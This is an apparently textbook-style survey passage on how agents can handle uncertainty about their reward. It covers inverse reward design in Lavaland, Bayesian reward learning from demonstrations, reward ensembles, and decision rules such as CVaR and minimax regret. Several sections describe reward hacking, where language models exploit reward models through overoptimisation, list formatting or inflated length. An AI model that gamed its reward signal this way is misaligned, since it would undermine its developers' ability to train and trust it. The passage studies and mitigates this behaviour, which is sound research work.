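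In the reward-hacking condition, the robot had two sensors, each with its own indicators for grass, dirt and target. Their readings always matched in training, so a reward based on either sensor fitted equally well. On the test map, lava registered as grass on the first sensor and as the target on the second. A robot that took its proxy reward literally could therefore drive to the lava if that proxy relied on the second sensor. A robot that considered both possible rewards had reason to prefer a target that registered on both sensors.

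The other two conditions had no terrain indicators. Instead, each cell produced 50 numbers drawn at random from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer wanted to give the target a value of 1, dirt 0.1 and grass −0.2, and had forgotten that lava might exist. In one condition, the researchers fitted a linear reward directly to the raw numbers, using 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains. In the other, a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the proxy gave each label its value.

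With ready-made features, robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than the literal robot in both conditions. The results with raw observations were similar, even though nobody had built a lava detector. Many weightings of the 50 numbers matched on the familiar terrains but differed on lava. Some penalised lava, which was enough to make a robot that planned for the worst case tend to avoid it.

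Every method did much worse with the classifier. The classifier had no label for lava, so there was a fair chance that it would label at least one lava cell as a target, which attracted the literal robot. Inverse reward design also had a harder task, because the behaviour it had to explain came from planning with the classifier's labels, which are not a linear function of the raw numbers. It had to find a linear reward that matched this behaviour and work out how uncertain that reward was. Finding a matching reward was much easier when the proxy was already linear in the raw numbers.

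The researchers counted only contact with lava, a measure that favours standing still. They had also chosen their planner by comparing several versions on the side-effect and reward-hacking features, so the results in those conditions may look somewhat better than they would elsewhere. They also note that a robot that plans for the worst case will avoid good surprises, such as "a giant pot of gold", as well as bad ones.

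### When the reward or the designer does not fit the model

The method can find the true reward only if the hypotheses include it or something close to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of describing terrain by its colour. Suppose the only features are a cell's red, green and blue values, and that lava is pure red, grass is pure green and the target is yellow, an equal mixture of the two. Under any linear reward, the value of the target is then the sum of the values of lava and grass. If both are negative, the target's value must be negative too, so no linear reward matches what the designer wants.

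An agent that assumes the wrong form of reward may show no sign of doubt. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) simulated a designer whose true reward included hundreds of interactions between features. When the agent wrongly assumed that the reward was linear, it became confident about the weights but had high regret in the test layouts.

The model also treats the designer's mistakes as random, and as rarer the more they reduce the true reward. Real designers may make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose the true weight on grass is −4, but Alice always overlooks damage to lawns and writes the proxy for the shortcut. The calculation from the example would then lower the probability of −4 from 50% to 14%.

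More proxies can make this worse. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate proxy for each training layout, so that no single function has to work in all of them. It combines the proxies by assuming they are independent given the true reward. If Alice made the same oversight in three layouts like the one in the example, the probability of the correct weight would fall to about 0.4%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say future work should model such systematic errors and study real designers.

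### Learning from demonstrations

An engineer may find it easier to show a robot what to do than to write a reward function. Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, tested this approach in a simulated village with grass, asphalt and mud. A person drove the robot almost entirely on asphalt, in an area without mud. The researchers then computed a posterior over 64 reward functions, one for each way of giving the three terrains weights of −2, −1, 0 or 1.

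The comparison method, standard inverse reinforcement learning, left mud at its starting weight of 0 because mud did not occur in the demonstrations. It gave grass a weight of −0.304, so a robot using these weights preferred mud to grass. The Bayesian method gave mud −0.687 with a nearly uniform prior and −1.253 with an informed prior, which can encode the designer's existing preferences between terrains. Both were lower than the corresponding weights for grass. The results below are averages over five runs on each test route.

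| | Standard method | Uniform prior | Informed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1: time in mud | 31% | 21% | 6% |
| Route 1: path length | 327 | 336 | 343 |
| Route 2: time in mud | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| Route 2: path length | 267 | 436 | 431 |
| Route 3: time in mud | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Route 3: path length | 465 | 455 | 493 |

The Bayesian robots spent less time in mud on every route, but on the second route they travelled over 60% further to avoid it, a detour that would have been wasted if the mud had been harmless.

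The range of allowed weights may explain why the robots avoided mud, which Ellis and colleagues attribute to the robots' uncertainty about it. The method was supposed to give a terrain the lowest allowed weight if the uncertainty about it, on a scale from 0 to 1, was at least 0.99. Otherwise it used the average weight under the posterior. The uncertainty about mud was 0.981 with the uniform prior and 0.797 with the informed one, so the rule for very uncertain terrain never applied. The allowed weights ranged from −2 to 1, with an average of −0.5, so mud had a negative weight before the robot had seen any demonstrations. With allowed weights from −1 to 2, it would have started with a positive one.

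The threshold also mattered. At 0.95, the method with the uniform prior would have given the same weight of −2 to grass, which the driver had avoided, and mud, which the driver had never seen. As in the easier Lavaland conditions, the robot had a feature for the new terrain. The simulator labelled mud correctly, so the experiment did not test whether a robot could recognise it as new.

If the expert is still available, the agent can ask for demonstrations where they would be most useful. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a grid world where the agent does not know the rewards for mud, water and lava. The paper assumes that the expert usually, but not always, chooses good actions, with the probability of an action proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the best expected return after taking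 that action. After each demonstration, the agent updates its posterior over the rewards and chooses the starting point for the next demonstration.

Requesting demonstrations wherever the expert's next action is hardest to predict can fail badly. The grid world contains a jail from which nobody can escape, so every action there is equally good and the expert chooses at random. An earlier method that did this could request demonstrations from the jail forever without learning anything. Bajgar and colleagues instead choose starting points that should reveal the most about the regret of the agent's current policy. They aim for a policy that is probably close to optimal, meaning that its return is within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ. To learn about lava this way, the agent needs an expert who can demonstrate what to do near it.

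### Asking the designer about rewards

Mindermann and colleagues keep the written reward but replace one large design task with a series of small questions. In their example, Alice wants an assistant to book cheap flights, but she would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. Her proxy reward penalises price and stopovers but not overnight flights. In training it correctly selects a $7 nonstop flight, and she does not notice the omission. The assistant then asks her to choose between two reward functions that ignore stopovers. One would select a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. She would not book either flight, but by choosing the second reward function she reveals that she dislikes flying overnight.

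A single proxy reward contains information only about which behaviour is best in the training layout, whereas these questions also compare worse options. In the experiments, the agent learned in one environment and then acted in 100 others with the same true reward. After as few as five small questions chosen at random, regret was lower than with ordinary inverse reward design, and choosing the most informative questions reduced it further. In the simulation with hundreds of interactions, questions about linear rewards were sufficient even when the true reward was nonlinear, provided that the agent's hypotheses included nonlinear rewards.

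However, Alice judges each option by the behaviour it produces in the training environment. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that the agent cannot infer the weight of a feature that is absent there, so a robot whose training environment has no lava could not learn lava's weight, no matter how many of these questions it asked.

In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) instead has the agent collect the layouts it meets after training into batches and ask the designer about each batch. In one experiment, each new batch contained features that had not appeared before. With six batches of five layouts and two questions per batch, the agent reached optimal performance after about 40 answers. It needed at most 30 when all features were present from the start.

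The designer had to answer each question separately for every layout in the batch. When Liampas used one answer for a whole batch, the agent's belief did not settle on any reward function. As in the experiments of Mindermann and colleagues, the answers came from a program that knew the true reward. People might find it much harder to judge reward functions by the behaviour those functions produce.

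Until a batch is complete, the agent has to act among features it hasn't been told about, so Liampas had it plan cautiously. While the agent knew little, its cautious routes roughly halved the variance of its return across the reward hypotheses, but they also earned much less reward, and some stayed close to the starting point. Liampas calls this "blindness to success". In an extreme form, when the penalty for uncertainty is high enough, the agent may prefer an action it knows to be harmful to a good one whose value is uncertain. The losses from caution largely disappeared once the designer's answers had nearly settled the reward. Questions can therefore solve the pot of gold problem, but only after the agent has encountered the gold and the designer has answered.

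### When the evidence cannot identify the reward

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes a prior-free method for cases where no further answers or demonstrations are available. It starts from the set of all reward hypotheses, called the *feasible set*. Each demonstration or comparison can rule out some candidates. Most existing methods arbitrarily pick one of the remaining candidates and treat it as the true reward. Lazzati and Metelli's method instead chooses the output that minimises the largest possible error across the feasible set.

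Their small experiment uses a three-lane road with balls, squares and triangles. A simulated person values the balls at 0.7, the squares at 0.1 and the triangles at 0.2. The task is to estimate how much more this person values always steering right than always steering left. The correct answer is 0.39. After one demonstration and five comparisons, the feasible rewards gave answers from −0.62 to 1.02. The method returned the midpoint, 0.2, with a guarantee that the error was at most 0.82. Choosing an arbitrary feasible reward could have given an error as large as 1.64.

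The guarantee may be more useful than the estimate. The range includes both positive and negative values, so the evidence did not show which policy the person preferred. A designer who saw an error bound of 0.82 would know to collect more evidence before relying on the estimate. But the bound exists only because Lazzati and Metelli restrict all rewards to between 0 and 1. For a terrain that never appears in the evidence, the guarantee can depend entirely on such limits, much as the weight for mud depended on the range that Ellis and colleagues allowed.

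*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) considers all reward functions that have a given correlation with the proxy reward in the situations that a trusted reference policy visits. The correlation does not constrain rewards in situations that policy never visits, so the worst-case reward there can be arbitrarily low. The paper guarantees improvement over the reference policy only for policies that stay within the situations the reference policy visits.

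To avoid excessive caution, Liu and colleagues also tried a narrower set of rewards, limited to those linear in known features. In a traffic simulation, the proxy rewarded speed while the true reward depended on commuting time. The linear version had the best worst-case performance when the researchers evaluated it with the proxy's features. When they used the true reward's features, some of which were missing in training, its worst-case performance declined, while the version without the linear assumption had nearly the same worst-case performance as before.

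## Ensembles of neural networks as reward hypotheses

Most of the methods in the previous section describe a reward as a weighted sum of known features, such as the number of lava cells on a route. An agent that learns from images usually has no list of such features. It can represent the reward function as a neural network instead, but a network may have millions of weights, and calculating a posterior over all of them is intractable. Mohammedalamen and colleagues therefore train a *reward ensemble*, which is a set of many networks trained on the same rewards (2,000 networks in one experiment), and treat each network as a reward hypothesis.

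### How the members come to agree and disagree

Each network in the ensemble, or *member*, predicts the reward for every action in a given situation. Each member starts with different random weights. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between predicted and actual rewards in the agent's past experience, which is shuffled separately for each member. All members learn from the same examples, so they end up making nearly the same predictions about familiar situations. In unfamiliar situations, which the examples don't cover, their predictions still depend on the starting weights and the order of the examples.

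A model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how this happens. Suppose it predicts that hitting an obstacle on the road earns the car *a* times its speed, and that hitting one on the shoulder earns *a* + *b* times its speed. The unknown *x* from the earlier sections is then *a*. All collisions in training happen on the shoulder, so each update changes *a* and *b* by the same amount. Training therefore brings *a* + *b* to the correct value of −2 but leaves the difference between *a* and *b* at its initial value.

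| Member | Starting a and b | Trained a and b | Shoulder collision, per unit of speed | Road collision, per unit of speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 and 0.1 | −0.8 and −1.2 | −2 | −0.8 |
| 2 | −0.3 and 0.3 | −1.3 and −0.7 | −2 | −1.3 |
| 3 | 0.2 and −0.6 | −0.6 and −1.4 | −2 | −0.6 |

The members give the shoulder exactly the same value but give x three different values. Driving into an obstacle at speed 3 scores higher than changing lanes only if x is above −1/3. All three values are below that, so every member ranks changing lanes higher. With larger starting weights, the values of x would spread more widely, and some members would rank driving into the obstacle higher. The spread in this model comes entirely from how the researcher set the starting weights. The order of the examples makes no difference here, although it can in a network with several layers.

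An agent can measure how much the ensemble members disagree without knowing the true reward, for example by taking the standard deviation of their predictions. High disagreement indicates that the training examples do not determine the reward. Low disagreement is harder to interpret because the members may all be wrong in the same way.

### In what sense an ensemble is a belief

In the two-weight model, if a and b start as independent draws from the same normal distribution, the values of x across a large ensemble follow exactly the Bayesian posterior with that distribution as the prior. *Uncertainty Quantification in Scientific Machine Learning* (2022) notes that ensembles have this property for linear models but not for standard neural networks. With neural networks, the members are separate best fits at the peaks of the posterior, and the ensemble leaves out the many networks that fit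 almost as well.

Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, show that ensembles are nevertheless Bayesian in a weaker sense. In *empirical Bayes*, the prior is estimated from the data instead of being chosen beforehand. The prior that makes the observed data most probable puts all its probability on the weight settings that fit the data best. Since these settings all fit equally well, the posterior is the same as the prior. A five-member ensemble then corresponds to a posterior that gives 20% probability to each member's weights.

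The theorem assumes that every member reaches the best possible fit. It also holds for any selection of best-fitting settings, including five copies of the same network, so it does not show that the members will differ where the agent lacks experience. Whether they differ depends on the starting weights, the network's architecture and the training procedure, which together act as an unstated prior. Mohammedalamen and colleagues therefore call their ensemble a "posterior-like belief".

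### Why every member is sure of a constant reward

Suppose the agent can ask for help, and asking always earned a reward of 0.25 in training. A network's last layer predicts the reward for an action by adding a constant, called the bias, to a weighted sum of features that earlier layers compute from the image. The network can fit the reward for asking perfectly with a bias of 0.25 and weights of zero. Training procedures commonly favour small weights, so Mohammedalamen and colleagues expect every member of the ensemble to approach this solution. The image then has no influence on the prediction, so all members predict 0.25 even for an image unlike any in the training data.

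For the other actions, the predicted reward has to depend on the image, so the members can disagree. An agent that avoids uncertain rewards will therefore tend to ask for help with strange images, even though nobody labelled asking as safe. But the members' confidence about the reward for asking is also an extrapolation, so if the help button is broken in the new building, they will all wrongly predict 0.25.

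A single network can sometimes produce this kind of caution. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found on eight datasets that predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs become less familiar. This constant is close to the best prediction the network could make without using its input. The researchers' explanation is that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals in the later layers, so the biases dominate.

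In one of their tasks, a network predicted rewards, which were +1 for labelling a picture correctly, −4 for labelling it wrongly and 0 for abstaining. With ten labels, the average reward for choosing any one label is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so a network that resorts to predicting average rewards will abstain. As the researchers added noise to the pictures, the network abstained more often, whereas a standard classifier never abstained.

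This drift towards the average is not reliable. Kang and colleagues found exceptions, such as images deliberately altered to fool the network. In the digit task of Mohammedalamen and colleagues, falling back on averages would also have led the agent to ask for help, but an agent with a single network asked for help on less than 2% of clothing images. The drift could even make disagreement between ensemble members a misleading measure of uncertainty. Members trained on the same rewards would drift towards the same averages, so they may agree more closely as the situation becomes less familiar.

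### Ensembles of values, policies and transitions

Researchers also build ensembles whose members predict something other than the reward for a single step. In a *value ensemble*, each member predicts the return, so disagreement can come from uncertainty about future rewards, the transitions or the agent's future behaviour. This disagreement can still serve as a collision warning, because the warning is useful even if the source of the uncertainty is unknown. In a *dynamics ensemble*, the members predict the next state. On a snowy road they might disagree about where the car will stop, but they don't predict how bad a collision would be. The members of a reward ensemble are complete reward functions, which a planner can combine with known transitions to compare policies.

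The members of a *policy ensemble* choose actions. In LEEP, the four-policy method described earlier, the combined policy gives weight to any action that at least one member favours. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) split a set of preferences between pairs of answers into separate parts and train one language model policy on each. Their combined policy instead gives an answer a high probability only if every member does.

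In their tests, judges preferred this policy's answers to the starting model's in 76.1% of cases for one model and 87.2% for another. The better of two other cautious methods reached 70.7% and 82.8%. Adding members beyond a certain number made two of the models worse, because each member had less data to learn from. Mohammedalamen and colleagues avoid this problem by training every member on all the data, but their members then differ only in their starting weights and the order in which they see the data.

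### Errors that all members share

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much an ensemble loses when its members make similar mistakes. They study models that score the answers of language models, but the algebra applies to any ensemble whose predictions an agent averages. Suppose there are J members, each with an error of variance σ² and an average of zero, and that the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ. Then:

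Variance of the average prediction's error = σ² × (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J

Expected disagreement (variance between members) = σ² × (1 − ρ) × (J − 1) / J

If the members' errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), averaging five members reduces the variance of the error to a fifth of a single member's. If ρ is 0.5, five members are equivalent to only 1.67 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only two. As ρ rises, the average becomes less reliable while the members disagree less. At ρ = 1, their errors are identical and they never disagree.

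No calculation on the members' predictions can reveal the shared part of their error. Afrin and Shihab prove this by adding any amount to the true reward and subtracting it from every member's error, which leaves all the predictions unchanged. The three members in the table predict rewards of −0.8, −1.3 and −0.6 for x, which average −0.9. Their disagreement is the same whether the true value is −0.9, which would make the average exactly right, or −2.

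Shared errors matter more when an agent searches for high rewards, because the search is more likely to find cases where the prediction is too high. Suppose the agent picks the highest-scoring of K candidates, and let v be the variance of the error in the ensemble's average prediction. If the errors have no heavier tails than a normal distribution, the expected overestimate is at most √(2v log K), apart from any constant offset. Raising K from 10 to 1,000 increases this limit by 73%. A larger ensemble reduces v, but not below the variance of the error its members share.

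In an experiment by Afrin and Shihab, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each of a set of maths problems, and up to five reward models scored them. On 120 test problems, averaging the scores of all five reward models picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than using a single model. Averaging also reduced overestimation of the reward, and none of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores picked correct answers significantly more often. However, the language model rarely solved these problems, so the test had little power to distinguish the methods. In another of their tests, four reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

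Finding a shared error requires outside evidence, such as checking some of the answers. Afrin and Shihab derive a guarantee from such checks. With 80 pairs of answers, the guarantee was too loose to be informative, and they estimate that a useful one would require about 100,000 pairs.

### False rewards in a rarely visited room

Averaging an ensemble's predictions can correct errors that its members do not share. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a learned reward function could train a new agent from scratch. A simulated judge compared short pieces of behaviour from a first agent, the *sampler*. A reward model learned from these comparisons while the sampler learned from the reward model. The researchers then froze the reward model, used it to train a second agent, the *relearner*, and scored both agents with the true reward.

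One test world had two rooms joined by a doorway, and the agent earned its reward by staying in the inside room. The sampler usually stayed there, so the comparisons contained little information about the outside room, and individual reward models sometimes predicted very high rewards there by accident. The sampler still behaved well, but relearners trained on a single reward model varied. Some did much better than their samplers, and almost as many did much worse, with a true return near zero.

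The researchers then used the average of five reward models, each trained on its own random resample of the comparisons. Over 20 runs, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler, and the samplers performed much as before. The five models tended to have false peaks in different places. If one model predicts a reward of 10 in some corner and the other four predict 0, the average is 2, which may not be enough to draw the agent out of the inside room. Averaging fixed the problem without a penalty for disagreement, but it would have failed if all five models had overestimated the same corner.

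In a second experiment, McKinney and colleagues used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. When they gave the sampler more training between rounds of comparisons, it performed better but the relearners performed worse. The number of comparisons stayed the same, but with the longest training almost all of them were of good running. They suggest that the reward model then had too few examples of the transition from bad running to good, which a new agent has to make. They found no significant effect of this kind in the small worlds, and they warn that ensembles may not solve the same problem at a larger scale.

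### Hypotheses that differ on purpose

In CoinRun, every training level has its coin at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "reach the end" fit the rewards equally well. Giving the networks in an ensemble different random starting weights does not guarantee that any of them will learn "get the coin". The Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE), from the company Aligned AI, looks for reward hypotheses that differ in the new levels. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) describe it in their paper *CoinRun* as a form of diversification. Diversification methods train several models that all fit the labelled examples but rely on different features or give different answers on unlabelled ones.

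The ACE agent first learned in ordinary levels. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving rewards, moving mainly to the right and saving the images from its first 50 steps in each. ACE compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two reward hypotheses, one for reaching the end of the level and one for getting the coin.

Armstrong and colleagues used the two hypotheses to set the rewards for two agents. A "prudent" agent maximised the average of the two hypotheses. For the other agent, a person could choose the right hypothesis by looking at one typical high-scoring image for each. That agent then trained for 100,000 steps in the new levels with the chosen hypothesis as its reward. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 levels.

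| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random choice among moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both hypotheses | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the hypothesis | 71.70% |

The first row shows how often an agent gets the coin simply by running into it. The standard agent beat this rate by 3.63 points, perhaps only because it avoided monsters and lava, and it often ran past the coin. The prudent agent beat the rate by 9.92 points, and the agent with human feedback beat it by 16.20 points.

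Armstrong and colleagues say that ACE uses no new reward information in the new environment. This is true of the prudent agent, but the person's choice supplied one bit of information about which reward was correct, so the prudent agent's 65.42% is the fairer test of the claim. ACE also needs images from the new levels before it can form its hypotheses. The car in the first section has no such images, because it has never seen an obstacle on the road. The algorithm is proprietary, and the paper does not explain how it finds the two hypotheses, so the result is hard to reproduce or extend to other games.

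### Reward ensembles in language-model training

The same problem occurs with language models. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. Developers then train a language model to produce answers that score highly, or have it generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n. Both methods favour answers unlike those that people compared, where the reward model may be wrong. Beyond some point, the score can keep rising while quality falls, which researchers call *overoptimisation* or reward hacking.

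*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that an ensemble was almost always better than a single reward model. In best-of-n selection, methods that penalised disagreement or used the lowest score in the ensemble showed no overoptimisation. In reinforcement learning, these methods reduced overoptimisation, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for departing from the original language model. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduced the computation needed by giving one shared network three separate output layers. This also reduced overoptimisation compared with a single reward model.

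Sharing most of a network may limit how much an ensemble's members can differ. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and turned each into five reward models. The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on familiar comparisons, but two that came from different original models disagreed more than half the time about the best of 16 answers. In a summarisation task, the selected summary beat one from the unimproved language model 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five from the same original model and 90% with five from different ones. Varying the seed only in the last stage of training therefore gave less than half of the improvement.

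Even in the more diverse ensembles, members shared some errors. When a language model was trained on their average score for helpfulness, the share of its answers in list format rose to about 50%. In the human comparisons, the share was about 8% for both preferred and rejected answers. Summaries doubled in length when the aim was quality, and became shorter and less specific when the aim was factual accuracy. All members rewarded these habits, so the errors did not show up as disagreement between them.

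### Conservative training before the ensemble

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that a language model was more likely to exploit a reward model if its earlier training had kept it close to its original behaviour. They first trained a model with 14 billion weights on a fixed set of preferences, using three strengths of penalty for departing from the original model. They then trained each version further on the average score of three smaller reward models and tracked its accuracy on school maths problems. They measured damage by adding up the stretches in which the score had improved more than the accuracy, relative to their starting values. The damage was 31.1 with the weakest penalty, 43.0 with the middle one and 145.8 with the strongest.

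They attribute this to conservative training making answers less varied and moving them away from the reward models' training data, where the ensemble is unreliable. Their measurements support only part of this explanation. Disagreement in the ensemble rose with the penalty, from 1.80 to 2.09. But the models' outputs before further training were almost equally varied in all three versions, and the most conservative version's answers were slightly closer to the reward models' training data.

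The damage figures are also hard to interpret. Accuracy was ahead of the score on the paper's scale most of the time, and the measure excludes those periods. The setting that made the first stage more conservative also strengthened a penalty in the second, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of a more conservative first stage. It covered only three settings and one family of models, so the result is a reason to test conservative training before relying on it, but not evidence that it is generally harmful. The second stage also trained the models on the average score alone, so it did not use the disagreement.

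### Prediction error instead of disagreement

An agent can also use a single reward model to estimate how unfamiliar a situation is. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a second network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal features for typical answers. The predictor tends to make larger errors on unusual answers. The method subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward model's score and picks the answer with the highest adjusted score. Exploration methods instead add the same kind of error to the reward as a bonus for novelty.

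A language model with 3 billion weights generated up to 512 answers per problem. The predictor was trained only on the first of three problem sets. The table shows the share of selections from 512 answers that were correct.

| Problem set | Reward model alone | Reward model and prediction error | Prediction error alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| Harder maths | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
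| Mixed reasoning | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On school maths, the reward model alone had reached 79.3% with fewer answers to choose from, so the penalty prevented a decline and added a little accuracy. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward model worked best, which shows how misleading its scores had become. The choice of features also mattered. When the predictor learned to reproduce a random network's features instead, accuracy on school maths with 512 answers was at most 74.9% at any penalty weight. A more powerful predictor also did slightly worse, because it reproduced the features of unusual answers too well.

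These experiments did not include an ensemble, so they show that prediction error can replace ensemble disagreement, but not that it works better. In principle, prediction error can detect unfamiliar answers that every member of an ensemble would overrate, because it does not depend on members making different mistakes. However, it penalises unusual answers whether they are good or bad. In one example from the paper, a long wrong answer that ignored the required format fell from first to 996th out of 1,000, while a short correct answer in the usual format rose from 976th to first. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a preference for familiar formatting.

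Prediction error is also less useful for planning than an ensemble. An ensemble whose members predict −0.8, −1.3 and −0.6 for x gives the agent three reward functions, and changing lanes is better than driving on under all of them. A large prediction error would indicate only that a collision on the road is unfamiliar.

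## Decision rules that turn reward hypotheses into caution or risk-taking

When one action has the highest return under every reward hypothesis, as changing lanes did for the three ensemble members above, the agent can take it. When the best action differs between hypotheses, the agent needs a decision rule, which turns a policy's returns under the different hypotheses into a single score. Suppose the car has an obstacle in its path and ten equally likely reward hypotheses. Driving on has a return of +3 under the eight hypotheses in which the obstacle is harmless and −3 under the other two. Avoiding the obstacle has a return of +1 under all ten. Whether the car drives on or avoids the obstacle depends on the decision rule.

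### Why averaging produces no caution

The most obvious rule is to maximise the expected return over the belief. With known transitions, as the first section explained, a change of hypothesis alters the rewards r but not the policy's visit frequencies d, so

average of Σ d × rᵢ = Σ d × (average of rᵢ)

Planning with the whole belief therefore gives the same policy as planning with only the mean reward function. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, this discards all the uncertainty the agent has computed. Driving on has a mean return of (8 × 3 − 2 × 3)/10 = 1.8, so the car drives on, as it would if the return were certain to be 1.8. It would also drive on if the two harmful hypotheses gave −6 instead of −3.

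Uncertainty can still influence such an agent if it will learn more about the reward while it acts, because gathering information is then valuable. The equivalence also fails when transitions are uncertain, since the best policy for the average transitions may not have the best average return. Neither case applies to the car, which receives no rewards after training and knows its transitions.

### Scoring the bad cases

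The table applies seven rules to the example. Jᵢ is the policy's return under hypothesis i, and J₍₁₎, J₍₂₎ and so on are the same returns sorted from lowest to highest. Jᵢ* is the best return that either action achieves under hypothesis i. The car takes the action with the higher score.

| Rule | Score | Driving on | Avoiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (J₁ + … + J₁₀)/10 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Worst case | min Jᵢ | −3 | 1 |
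| CVaR, worst half | (J₍₁₎ + … + J₍₅₎)/5 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Variance penalty, c = 0.2 | mean − c × variance | 0.65 | 1 |
| Exponential rule, τ = 2 | −τ ln(mean of e^(−Jᵢ/τ)) | −0.14 | 1 |
| Largest regret | −max(Jᵢ* − Jᵢ) | −4 | −2 |
| Best case | max Jᵢ | 3 | 1 |

The worst-case rule ignores how likely each hypothesis is, so a hypothesis the agent considers almost impossible counts as much as any other. Chen and Bowling (2012), in *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization*, add that the rule makes no sense when the agent's belief sets no lower limit on returns. An ensemble of neural networks can have this problem, because each added network may predict a worse collision than all the others.

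*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) averages an action's returns over a chosen fraction of the belief, taking the hypotheses where the returns are lowest. With ten equally likely hypotheses, a fraction of k/10 means averaging the k lowest returns. Driving on has a CVaR of −3 when k is 1 or 2, and 3 − 12/k when k is larger. The car therefore avoids the obstacle when k is 5 or less and drives on when k is 7 or more. At k = 6 the two actions tie with a score of 1. At k = 10 the rule is the same as the mean.

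Another option is to maximise the return that a policy reaches with some required probability, which financial analysts call value at risk. If the required probability is 80%, driving on scores +3, and it would still score +3 if the two harmful hypotheses gave −3,000, because the score does not depend on how bad the remaining 20% are. At 90%, the score drops to −3. Chen and Bowling also note that finding the best policy under this rule is NP-hard in general, so no efficient algorithm for all cases is known. CVaR is easier to optimise and accounts for the size of the losses.

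### Penalties for disagreement

The variance penalty lowers a policy's score when the hypotheses disagree about its return. The returns from driving on have a variance of 5.76, so the car avoids the obstacle if the weight c is above about 0.14. But unusually high returns also increase the penalty. Suppose another action returned +1 under eight hypotheses and +11 under the other two. It would never be worse than avoiding the obstacle and could be much better. Its mean is 3 and its variance is 16, so with c = 0.2 it scores −0.2, and the car rejects it. This cannot happen under the worst-case, CVaR and exponential rules, because raising a policy's return under some hypotheses never lowers its score.

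The exponential rule, also called the entropic rule, scores a policy as if an adversary could change the agent's belief. The score is the policy's expected return under the new belief plus τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the new belief is from the old one. The adversary minimises this score by moving probability towards the hypotheses with low returns, while the divergence term penalises large changes. With τ = 2, the adversary's best choice raises the probability of the two harmful hypotheses from 20% to 83%.

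*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann et al., 2026) shows how this formula connects three rules that developers use with ensembles of reward models. As τ grows, changing the belief is penalised so heavily that the score approaches the mean. As τ shrinks towards zero, the score approaches the worst case. If the returns follow a normal distribution, the score is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ, which is the variance penalty with c = 1/(2τ).

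The car's returns are far from normally distributed, because those under the harmful hypotheses are well below the rest. At τ = 4, the variance formula gives driving on a score of 1.08, so the car would drive on, while the exact formula gives it 0.89, so the car would avoid the obstacle. At τ = 0.5, the variance formula gives −3.96, lower than the return under any hypothesis. Hahami and colleagues illustrate the same problem with ten reward models, eight of which give a suspect answer a high score.

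They nevertheless recommend the variance formula for small ensembles. A single low prediction can dominate the exact formula when τ is small, and little can be estimated from a few members about the shape of the distribution beyond its mean and variance. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71% with five members. As a default for τ, they suggest reusing the coefficient that already controls how far a language model may depart from its original behaviour during training. But they acknowledge that the two coefficients have different purposes and need not be equal, so a designer still has to decide how cautious the model should be.

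### Regret and optimism

We used regret to compare layouts in the earlier section on training, and we can also use it to compare hypotheses. Avoiding the obstacle earns 2 less reward than driving on if the obstacle is harmless, while driving on earns 4 less than avoiding it if the obstacle is harmful. The car therefore minimises its largest regret by avoiding the obstacle.

The car can reduce its largest regret by choosing at random. If it drives on with probability p, its regret is 2(1 − p) under the harmless hypotheses and 4p under the harmful ones. The largest regret is smallest when the two are equal, at p = 1/3, where it is 1.33. A car that follows this rule therefore hits one obstacle in three. Under the worst-case rule, any chance of driving on would lower the score. The regret rule also ignores probabilities, so p would still be 1/3 if eight hypotheses were harmful and two harmless.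 Minimising the average regret accounts for probabilities, but produces the same behaviour as maximising the mean return, because the best return under each hypothesis does not depend on the policy.

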